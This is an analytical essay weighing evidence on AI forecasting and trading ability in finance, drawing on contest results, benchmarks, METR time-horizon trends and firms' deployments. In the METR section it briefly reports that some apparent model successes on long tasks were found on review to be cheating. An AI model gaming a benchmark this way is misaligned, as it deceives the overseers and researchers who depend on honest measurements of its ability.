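| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The last result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. Its p-value of 0.935 implies that luck typically moves the average by about three points. Either team could plausibly have a true lead of six points, so the two may not be as close as they look. Individual professionals were also still stronger than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten in the summer.

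The professionals may also have had some help from AI. Top forecasters already use it to find information, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen. A year earlier, the author had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The author changed their mind mostly because of how much research an AI can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

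Metaculus also runs a finance-only contest called Market Pulse. Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that Preseen's bot had recently won it, ahead of all the human entrants. Alexander guessed at the time that the best bots were very slightly better than the best people at finance and very slightly worse at everything else. The spring comparison offers a little support for this. According to Metaculus, the bot team beat the professionals by an average of 3.5 points on questions that asked for a number, but lost on yes-or-no questions. Many financial questions ask for a number, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. But the comparison had fewer than 30 numeric questions, so the bots' lead on them could easily be chance.

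### Thirty-five dollars into two million

The firms that build these systems report profits. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Theo Summer, a founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch, another start-up, reported a 6% gain on $100,000 at Kalshi between June and September 2026. It also told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances shares owned against shares sold short so that general market moves roughly cancel out.

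Both companies sell forecasts or plan to, and Preseen's other founder says hedge funds are the quickest buyers, so these figures are also advertising. The stock-market claim is hard to assess without the dates and the portfolio's volatility. If it covered six months and volatility was 20% a year, luck would typically move the return by 14 percentage points, and the t-statistic would be about 1.8.

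Luck is a less likely explanation for the Kalshi fortune. If every bet had been fair, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million would have been at most 1 in 55,000. Among the millions of people who use prediction markets, a few could still do it by luck if enough of them tried, but it would be a strange coincidence if one of them also ran an AI forecasting company. Some of the profit probably came from skill, though not necessarily from forecasting better than the best people. An AI can search hundreds of small markets a week for mistakes, while a person may need hours to find and analyse one.

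Such a return can't continue, because each mistaken price is worth only so much. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and other traders offer 1,000 contracts at each of the following prices:

| Price | Expected profit per contract | Expected profit on 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 10 cents | $100 |
| 52 cents | 8 cents | $80 |
| 55 cents | 5 cents | $50 |
| 60 cents | 0 | $0 |

A trader can expect to earn at most $230 here, by spending $1,570 on the first 3,000 contracts. Someone with $35 can spend it all on contracts at 50 cents and expect to make 20%. For someone with $1.94 million, the full $230 is a gain of about 0.01%. Traders with large accounts therefore need to find far more pricing mistakes or trade in far bigger markets, which attract more skilled opponents.

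Summer's account doubled about every two weeks, a rate that would have taken it past $100 billion in another seven months. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. FutureSearch gained about $6,000 in three months, which may be a better guide to what a good forecasting system can earn with an account of that size.

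### How predictable the future is

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they argue that human limits leave machines a lot of room to improve on people at chess. But world events depend so much on chance that much of the error in forecasting them is unavoidable, and the two believe the best human forecasters are already close to the lowest error possible.

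The Brier score, where lower is better, shows how the best forecasters could have little room to improve. If an event has a 60% chance, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.24. Someone who says 58% has an expected score of 0.2404, so knowing the true odds would improve their score by only 0.0004. The disagreement is about whether the best forecasters are usually two or twenty percentage points from the true odds.

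Alexander wrote in July that he had not found a decisive refutation. He replied more fully in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, where he put the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. He was answering Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of American football games and box office revenue. Prediction markets in that study had only 3% to 6% less error than simple statistical models, which suggests that little was left to predict. Alexander replied that football is unusually unpredictable because sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. The football markets improved on a 50% guess by about 0.04 on the Brier score, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions.

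This reply shows that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but not that AI can forecast it much better than people do, because people have already achieved the 0.13. To argue that AI has much room to improve, Alexander relies on three analogies, using a scale on which professionals score about 35, the best AI about 30 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it improves on the forecasting team Samotsvety by as much as that team, by its own account, improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. If the best forecasters are as far from perfection as the best human chess players seem to be, it would reach 85. He admits that the conversions are rough and that he relied on AI for some of them.

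He then translates these scores into prices. For events that a prediction market puts at 50% and that then happen, the three hypothetical AIs would give average probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%. Even the first AI would be worth a lot to a trader. It could average 54% by correctly giving half of all events priced at 50% a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance. Each 50-cent contract would then bring an expected profit of 14 cents, or 28%, until other traders had the same AI.

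The Metaculus comparison could settle much of this. If the bots' score stays near zero for several more rounds while the underlying models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. They will look wrong if it rises to ten, and one round would probably be enough to detect a lead that large. A score of ten is like giving 66% to outcomes that the professionals put at 60%. The scores already show a faint sign of a plateau, though they are too noisy to make much of it. The bots gained about two points a month between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. At that pace they would have led by about seven points in the summer, but they only drew level. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later.

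If the professionals in such a test use the latest language models, their forecasts will improve along with the bots', and the gap could stay near zero even if AI alone has far surpassed people alone. Metaculus would therefore need a second human team that may use only simple tools. It would also have to score geopolitical questions separately, since Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about those.

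The dispute matters less for when AI will match skilled people than for whether it can go on to earn profits that no person could, because both sides accept that AI can reach the human level. The Metaculus contests can't settle the second question because they don't require anyone to beat a market price. A better test would record an AI's probabilities and real-money market prices at the same moment, for several hundred questions chosen in advance, and count only the contracts the AI could have bought.

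## Measuring the rest of a finance professional's work and projecting the trend

Most people in finance spend little of their day predicting prices or placing orders. Their other work, such as reading filings and writing reports, is easier to test than trading because a grader can often check it the same day. Researchers have measured how quickly AI is improving at long tasks, but mostly in software, so the trend may not show when AI will be able to do a trader's job.

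### Testing research ideas

*Report2Alpha-Bench*, whose strategies for Chinese shares lost most of their profit to trading costs, mainly tests quantitative research. Each model gets a broker's report describing a possible pattern in share prices, and market data with 1,454 fields. It turns the idea into a factor, a program that scores every share every day to predict which will do better than the others. In each of seven rounds, it can propose up to 100 hypotheses, see how they would have done in 2022 and 2023, and revise them. A run takes 1.6 to 7.9 hours.

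No person or language model grades the work. A fixed rule picks the factors that did best in 2022 and 2023, skips any that closely resemble one already picked, and combines the rest into one signal. The software then replays that signal on 2024 and 2025, after removing returns that come from the market, industries and common styles. If S is the annual Sharpe ratio of the higher-rated half of the shares, measured against all of them, then

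score = 100 × S / 6, up to a maximum of 100, or zero if S is below 2.

Four models each worked on seven reports.

| Model | Score from first-round ideas | Score after all rounds | Reports with S of 2 or more | Sharpe ratio of 20 best factors, 2022–2023 | Same factors, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.0 | 74.7 | 7 | 3.93 | 3.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 17.0 | 56.6 | 5 | 3.83 | 2.78 |
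| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.1 | 35.8 | 4 | 3.73 | 2.29 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 3 | 3.67 | 2.03 |

The models' best factors performed about equally well on the data the models could see. Differences appeared only on later data, so a manager comparing backtests would have had almost no way to choose between the models.

One report claimed that shares with similar price charts later behave similarly. GPT-6.1 Sol removed parts of the report's method one at a time, found that some made no difference, and switched to a different idea, based on prices within the day. It scored 82.1. DeepSeek kept adjusting the original method's settings and scored zero because none of its 123 factors was good enough for the selection rule. Across all 28 runs, models tended to score higher when their ideas within a round were less alike.

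The benchmark has no human baseline. The first-round scores show how much the models gained by revising their ideas, but nobody gave a quantitative researcher the same report, data and eight hours. The models also had a lot of human help. The prompt for the stage where they reviewed their results was about 26,000 Chinese characters long and drew on researchers' experience of how to avoid being misled by old data. The average score was 35.9 when the models chose their own final factors and 48.4 when the fixed rule chose them, although the models' instructions also penalised frequent trading and the scoring did not. The models' training data may also have included information about 2024 and 2025.

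Market results can also serve as training data. *AlphaPilot* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding it when its formulas predicted later returns on Chinese shares. In tests starting in July 2025, its portfolios had average Sharpe ratios of 2.46 and 2.86 on two share indices, after trading costs of 0.1%. These were the best results among the methods compared, including a Qwen model almost 60 times as large without this training. The portfolios only held shares, so their returns include the market's overall return. But if the advantage over the larger model is real, a trading firm with its own data could improve faster than the trend in general-purpose models suggests.

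### Filings, spreadsheets and reports

An equity analyst's work is harder to score automatically. The *Finance Agent Benchmark*, which Bigeard and colleagues published in 2025, contains 537 questions that finance experts wrote about recent American company filings. The tasks range from looking up a figure to building a financial model. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, answered 46.8% correctly when it could search the web and the regulator's database. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the best score today is probably higher.

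The more recent *Investor's Last Exam* (2026) covers a whole piece of research on a company, based only on information available at a chosen date. *Report2Alpha-Bench* says that a language model scores its reports against written criteria. This method can grade arguments as well as numbers, but a well-written report can meet the criteria and still recommend a bad investment.

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations, including financial analysts, financial managers, personal financial advisers and people who sell securities. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation. Others in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with a human one without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI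 reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

A model as good as the professionals would win or tie at least half the time, so 83% suggests that graders usually liked GPT-5.4's work at least as much as the professionals'. But that figure covers all the occupations together, and the figure for finance could be higher or lower. Each task also comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, while a junior analyst often has to find out what the boss wants. A grader who reads a finished spreadsheet may also miss a wrong assumption that would cost a fund millions.

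### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers completed for pay. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's, and the AI passes a project only if its work is at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported pass rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

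Little of this work is finance. Most of the projects are in fields such as design, animation, architecture and game development, and the closest to an analyst's job is data analysis. The index is more useful as a warning that a low score doesn't mean AI is many years from doing paid projects, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. At 41.3%, a client would still reject or redo most of the work, and would have to check all of it to know which parts to keep.

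### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, developed a scale with no maximum score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks of that length in much less than two hours.

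METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where h is the 50% horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, and it is always shorter.

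*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure could be anything from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. It considers any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

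Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours proved illegitimate on review. It gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158.

METR updated its tests on November 20, 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

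### Extending the line

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches some target length is

years = doubling time in years × log₂(target length / present length).

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's own capability index because METR's older suite can't measure tasks that long. If this is a 50% horizon, 35 hours, the middle of the range, is a reasonable current starting point. Naam's comparisons also imply an 80% horizon of about nine hours.

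Suppose the target is a month of work, or 167 hours. At 50% reliability, 167 / 35 is 4.8, which takes 2.25 doublings. At 129 days each, that is about 0.8 years. The same calculation for stricter reliability gives much later dates:

| Reliability | Present length | Doublings needed | Years from December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 hours | 2.25 | 0.8 | Autumn 2027 |
| 80% | 9 hours | 4.2 | 1.5 | Mid-2028 |
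| 99% | 23 minutes | 8.7 | 3.1 | Early 2030 |

The 23 minutes in the last row is a guess, made by drawing METR's curve through the other two values. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. At 50% reliability, an employer would have to throw away half of these month-long projects, so the later dates are more relevant to most jobs.

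Errors in the present length have a fairly small effect on the projected date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the projected date by about five months.

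A change in the trend would matter more. The formula assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that this is not true even within METR's data. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks that take people a month. The extrapolation of ForecastBench scores came within a few months of the right date, but it covered only about a year and the test barely changed.

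### What happens on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks, which are messier than METR's. Between March and October 2026, the success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

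Naam concludes from such figures that the famous projections are badly wrong. He estimates that AI can do real tasks of up to 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Benchmarks imply nine hours, which is 33 times the OpenAI figure. Some of the gap comes from how tasks are timed. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for this still leaves at least a threefold gap.

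The dispute about speed depends partly on the reliability level used. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, if each group is placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). That horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon rose only from 12.7 to 16.4 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months.

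This calculation uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures lie well outside their range, but it shows how widely the answers can differ. A month-long task is 9.3 doublings from 16 minutes, which takes a little over three years at METR's pace and nearly 15 at the slower one. If finance work resembles OpenAI's research, AI may soon produce good first drafts of long projects but take years longer to become reliable at them. That delay will be much shorter if finance work resembles METR's tasks.

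Results on tasks closer to an analyst's work also suggest caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Which finance jobs the method suits

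The length of a trading task is hard to define. A trader might take three seconds to sell a bond after following the issuer for six months. The task could be the sale alone, which computers could do decades ago, or the whole six months of work, which is mostly conversations, half-formed opinions and decisions not to trade. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves other people. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so a year of unrelated small trades is not a year-long task either.

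Defining success at a task is a bigger problem. A spreadsheet whose total is right 55% of the time is useless, but a trader who is right about 55% of independent, evenly priced bets may be excellent. Because a good trade can lose money and a bad one can make money, METR could not score a single trade by its profit. It would need to know whether the trade was a good decision when the trader made it, and usually nobody knows that even afterwards.

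The measure works best for jobs with a clear result that a person could produce in a known time:

| Work | Would a time horizon be meaningful? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a published study, as Citadel's system does | Yes | The paper contains the answer |
| Writing and testing trading software | Yes | Close to METR's own tasks |
| Building a valuation model from given accounts and assumptions | Mostly | A grader can check the arithmetic and the links |
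| Choosing the assumptions for that model | Partly | Experts disagree, and results arrive years later |
| Finding a new trading signal | Partly | Later market data can test it, but with a lot of luck |
| Discretionary trading | No | One outcome says little about one decision |
| Market making | No | No person could do the fast part at any length |

Programmers, junior analysts and research assistants do much of the work near the top of the table. The projected dates are a rough guide for these workers if the software trend carries over to finance. For a discretionary trader, the dates have some bearing on the research behind a decision but almost none on the quality of the decision.

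This difference may also affect how fast AI improves. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success as it practises, has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each share-ranking formula on hundreds of shares over many days, but a decision about a currency crisis that happens once can't be tested that way.

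### Ten steps at 95%

High scores on the parts of a job can coexist with poor results on the whole. Suppose an equity analyst's recommendation takes ten steps, such as finding the right filing, extracting the figures, removing one-off items, forecasting sales and costs, calculating a value and writing the report. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, one mistake spoils the result, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct recommendation is

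0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

Four in ten reports would contain an error, even though the AI would score 95% on every benchmark of a single step. To get nine in ten reports right, it would need about 99% accuracy at each step, and to get 99 in 100 right, it would need 99.9%.

Real errors are not independent. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all the mistakes fall on the same few difficult companies, far more than 60% of the reports will be correct. A reviewer who finds and fixes four out of five mistakes after each step also reduces the error rate from 5% to 1%, which raises the chance of a correct report to 90%. An analyst can therefore get a lot of use from an AI that is too unreliable to work unsupervised.

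The weakest step can matter more than the average. Suppose an AI is 99% reliable at nine steps of a job but only 30% reliable at the tenth, such as noticing that a company's managers are avoiding a question. Its average score is 92%, but it completes the whole job correctly only 27% of the time.

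## Reading what financial firms deploy as evidence of capability

Tests of separate tasks can miss the one weak step that spoils a whole job. A trading firm would eventually see that weakness in its profits, so what firms let AI do is a different kind of evidence. Good traders are expensive, and a firm that makes better decisions earns more immediately, without having to find customers for a new product. The argument is that if AI could trade as well as skilled people, firms would already be using it for that work. Since few of them seem to be, AI probably can't trade that well.

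In *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (2025), reposted on the blog climateerinvest, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine describes the generic AI business model as "build an artificial superintelligence", then "ask it how to make money", then "do that". Levine was joking about AI companies and drew no conclusion about traders. The argument from deployment uses the same premise but reasons backward, concluding that nobody has built a superintelligence because nobody seems to be making money this way.

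### How much silence should count

The strength of the argument depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if AI is good enough divided by its probability if AI isn't. Multiplying the earlier odds that AI is good enough by this ratio gives the new odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone thinks there is an even chance that AI can run a large portfolio as well as a skilled trader, then looks for a firm that lets AI do so unsupervised and finds none. If AI has the ability, the chance of finding nothing is 30%, because firms may still be testing it or keeping quiet. If AI lacks the ability, the chance is 95%, since a few firms will deploy things that don't work. The ratio is

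0.30 / 0.95 = 0.32.

The odds fall from 1 to 0.32, which is a probability of 24%. Suppose instead that firms have such good reasons for delay and secrecy that the chance of finding nothing is 80% even when AI is good enough. The ratio is then 0.84, and the probability falls only to 46%. Most of the disagreement about this argument is over whether the chance of finding nothing when AI is good enough is closer to 30% or 80%.

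The same reasoning applies to positive evidence. Suppose a firm would announce an AI-run fund with 90% probability if AI is good enough and 60% probability if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an announcement would raise the probability that AI is good enough from 50% to 60%.

The absence of AI traders in December 2026 is also some evidence about the models of 2024, but very little about those released this autumn, because firms need time to test a strategy. It takes about four years of returns to distinguish a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 from luck, and even a bold firm will want some months of trading with its own money first.

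### Research help

In *ChatGPT Can’t Pick the Stocks* (2026), Levine distinguishes training a model on past prices, as quantitative funds do, from asking ChatGPT which shares will rise. Success with trained models of this kind is weak evidence that ChatGPT can pick stocks, so readers need to know which a firm has deployed.

Financial firms mostly use large language models to help with research. Business Standard reported in May 2026 that the models read news for quantitative firms and draft memos at hedge funds, while people stay in charge of trades with real money. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the McCombs School of Business, says the AlphaGPT system at the hedge fund manager Man Group drafts the reasons for trades and checks alternative data for anomalies before the data feed into trading signals. D. E. Shaw lets each trading desk build its own tools, and a central team makes sure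 the firm logs every prompt.

Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge fund managers, has trained its own model to sort documents. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* reports that this model did better than the general-purpose frontier models it was tested against on six sorting tasks from its investors' daily work. Each model's score was how often it gave a document the same label as the firm's investors. A high score shows that a model can copy their judgement about what is worth reading, but not that the judgement makes money.

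People who run quantitative funds describe a similar division of work. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* (November 30, 2026), Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, said that AI agents are most useful for exploring and implementing ideas from experienced researchers. He thinks they are poor at coming up with ideas because their training data contains a great deal of bad research on beating the market and hardly any good research. He also said that signals developed with AI often improve backtests enormously but live trading much less, even when researchers take strict precautions. His account fits the benchmark results, though he has an interest in clients continuing to pay for experienced researchers.

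### Trades within human limits

Poesis, a new American firm, lets AI agents make more of the decisions. The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the firm's agents choose 80 to 100 large American stocks and decide when to buy and sell them. People set the limits and approve the trades. These are presumably LLM agents working alongside other models. The founders have traded their own money this way since August 2026 and plan to admit clients early next year. The portfolio lost 0.3% in October, while the S&P 500 lost almost 1%, but the firm expects to hold each stock for about three years, so one month is too short to judge its performance.

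Poesis also let teams of agents run two strategies for a week with no human involvement. The agents stayed within their instructions in both. This was a useful safety test but far too short to measure skill.

Bridgewater's AI fund is the best-known case. It opened in July 2024 with almost $2 billion, after a test that began in late 2023 with about $100 million from the firm's flagship fund (Basak, 2024, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*). The fund combines both of Levine's methods. Bridgewater describes its own part as machine learning that works on tables of data and reaches conclusions people can explain. The fund also uses language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. Greg Jensen, who runs the fund, said in 2024 that machine intelligence generates the alpha and that people help with risk management, data and execution. He also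 said that language models hallucinate and don't know what greed and fear are, which suggests that he would not have let one run the fund alone.

The fund gained 11% in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*. It gained another 16.4% in 2026 up to September 29, according to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*, for a combined return of 29%. Pure Alpha, the firm's older flagship fund, gained 34% and 18.4% over nearly the same months, or 59% combined, but it may have taken more risk. Pure Alpha had earned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, so almost any rival might have compared well with it over those years.

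The AI fund has returned an average of 13.2% a year since late 2023, according to Reuters. If cash paid about 4%, the fund beat it by about 9 percentage points a year. Over a little less than three years, the t-statistic would reach 2 only if the fund's volatility was below about 8% a year, and many funds that bet on economies and interest rates are more volatile than that. The returns are respectable, but the record is too short to prove skill.

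### Trading without approval

In fast trading, machines already make decisions on their own. XTX Markets, a market maker based in London, uses machine learning to forecast the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, and trades on the forecasts. It has 300 employees and trades $250 billion a day, or more than $800 million per employee. Nobody could approve those trades one at a time. XTX Markets' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026) attributes the firm's pricing to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. These are specialised models that learn from market data, not chatbots.

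The firms that do this are spending heavily on computers. XTX owns more than 25,000 GPUs, and XTX Markets (2025) announced over €1 billion for data centres in Finland. One of Jane Street's Texas data centres holds 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks. In April 2026 the firm committed about $6 billion to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Their joint announcement gives the purpose as "training large, complex models on massive volumes of noisy data", which again points to specialised price models. *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure* (Faridi, 2026) reported another contract worth billions in August. Jane Street signed the largest deal in September, worth around $13 billion over five years, according to Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

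That deal costs about $2.6 billion a year. A firm pays that much only if it expects its models to earn more, so the contracts are better evidence than a press release about AI. But Jane Street and its rivals may also be buying computers to keep up with one another. The CoreWeave contract was also partly an investment. Jane Street bought $1 billion of the company's shares at 7% below the market price and became its fifth-largest shareholder, according to CNA's *Jane Street signs $6 billion AI cloud deal with CoreWeave, boosts stake*.

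Chinese quantitative funds beat human stock pickers by more than 20 percentage points in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China quant funds draw billions as AI trounces human traders*. Most seem to use specialised models that rank thousands of shares, more than any human team could research. The funds' assets more than doubled in less than a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan, and one leading firm, Ubiquant, raised 2.6 billion yuan in under two hours.

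One popular type of fund holds the shares in an index and lets a program adjust the amounts. On average, these funds beat their index by 4% in the first four months of 2026, less than half their lead a year earlier. Of these funds, 14% had beaten their index in every month since October, whereas a fund with an even chance each month would do so six months in a row only 1.6% of the time. Some of them probably have skill, unless many shared a factor exposure that happened to pay off.

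The best evidence on how much autonomy firms give language models is a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulators. They published the latest edition on October 26, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, mostly to advise people who then made the decision. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents for actions such as executing trades or starting payments.

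These percentages come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so 2% is about two firms. The survey covers financial services in general, and a bank's use of AI in customer service is weak evidence about trading. It also asked about agents, and many firms would not use that word for a price model that has traded by itself for years. The regulators' 2024 survey also produced a 2% figure, but Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* shows that this was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decisions, not the share of firms. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show whether autonomy has grown.

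### Why capable AI might stay out of sight

Liability gives managers a reason to delay deploying AI. The FCA expects firms to make senior managers personally responsible for AI systems. A manager who lets an agent trade will take the blame for a large loss but may get little credit for a slightly better year, so they might refuse a system that would benefit the firm.

Regulation and internal controls slow deployment further. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), banks and insurers said that their risk departments' caution may delay AI projects. Those departments traditionally approve a model after working out how its inputs lead to its outputs, and nobody can do that properly for a large language model. These constraints explain much of the slow deployment at banks, but less of it at a firm that trades its owners' money and has run neural networks for years.

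Alexander Izydorczyk writes in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a post on his blog magis, that hedge funds are almost certainly using language models to speed up quantitative research but have good reason to say little about it. He also thinks established funds will be slow to give up methods they learned through hard experience, which leaves room for newcomers. Alternative data is a precedent. Discretionary funds with few technical staff adopted it faster than quantitative funds, whose existing methods could not easily handle its short, messy records. Even a firm that can hide a strategy for some time would have difficulty hiding a $13 billion computer contract or the dismissal of most of its traders.

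A good strategy may also be too small to notice. In the earlier example, the strategy's gain of 0.10% per trade vanishes at an order of $10 million. It makes the most money with orders of about $4.4 million, but that is only about $1,500 per trade. The owner of such a strategy has no reason to advertise it or accept clients' money. Bridgewater has limited new investment in Pure Alpha and given money back to clients in the hope of better returns.

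Finally, firms and regulators worry that identical models will trade alike. The Bank of England is testing whether AI agents could make a sell-off worse by "herding", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The danger for a single firm is easier to calculate. If N traders take equal risk, each has a Sharpe ratio of S, and the correlation between every two is r, their combined Sharpe ratio is

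S × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)r)).

Ten people with ratios of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.1 have a combined ratio of 1.15. Ten copies of an AI that is exactly as good as each person, but with a correlation of 0.9 because they reason alike, have a combined ratio of only 0.52. To replace the human team, a single AI would have to be more than twice as good as any member. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a firm might keep its traders after AI has matched each one of them.

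### Why deployment can flatter AI

The simplest reason is marketing. Chinese investors used to look for a quantitative fund and now look for the one with the strongest AI, so every fund there benefits from making its AI sound advanced.

The AI label also often hides human choices. Shanghai Minority Asset Management spent five years changing from human stock picking to AI agents, but it trained its models on its founder's belief that excess returns come from other people's biases, and the agents look for signs of those biases. In early 2024, the exchanges punished Ningbo Lingjun, another Chinese firm, after its models sent a concentrated batch of sell orders. People at the firm then tightened the risk limits, began monitoring trades in real time and added signals with shorter horizons. The firm returned more than 70% on average in 2025, and those people deserve at least some of the credit.

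Sometimes a fund is mislabeled as an AI trader. Situational Awareness, the hedge fund of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gained 1,000% in two years and then lost about $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026, according to The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion*. A person was betting borrowed money on AI companies, so neither the gain nor the loss is evidence of how well AI trades.

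Failed funds also drop out of the evidence. Imagine 64 AI funds with no skill, each with an even chance of beating the index in a given year and each closing after its first bad year. After three years about eight remain, all with perfect records. Anyone who studies only those funds will conclude that AI beats the market. FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* argues that survivorship is also the easiest explanation for most long winning streaks by human investors.

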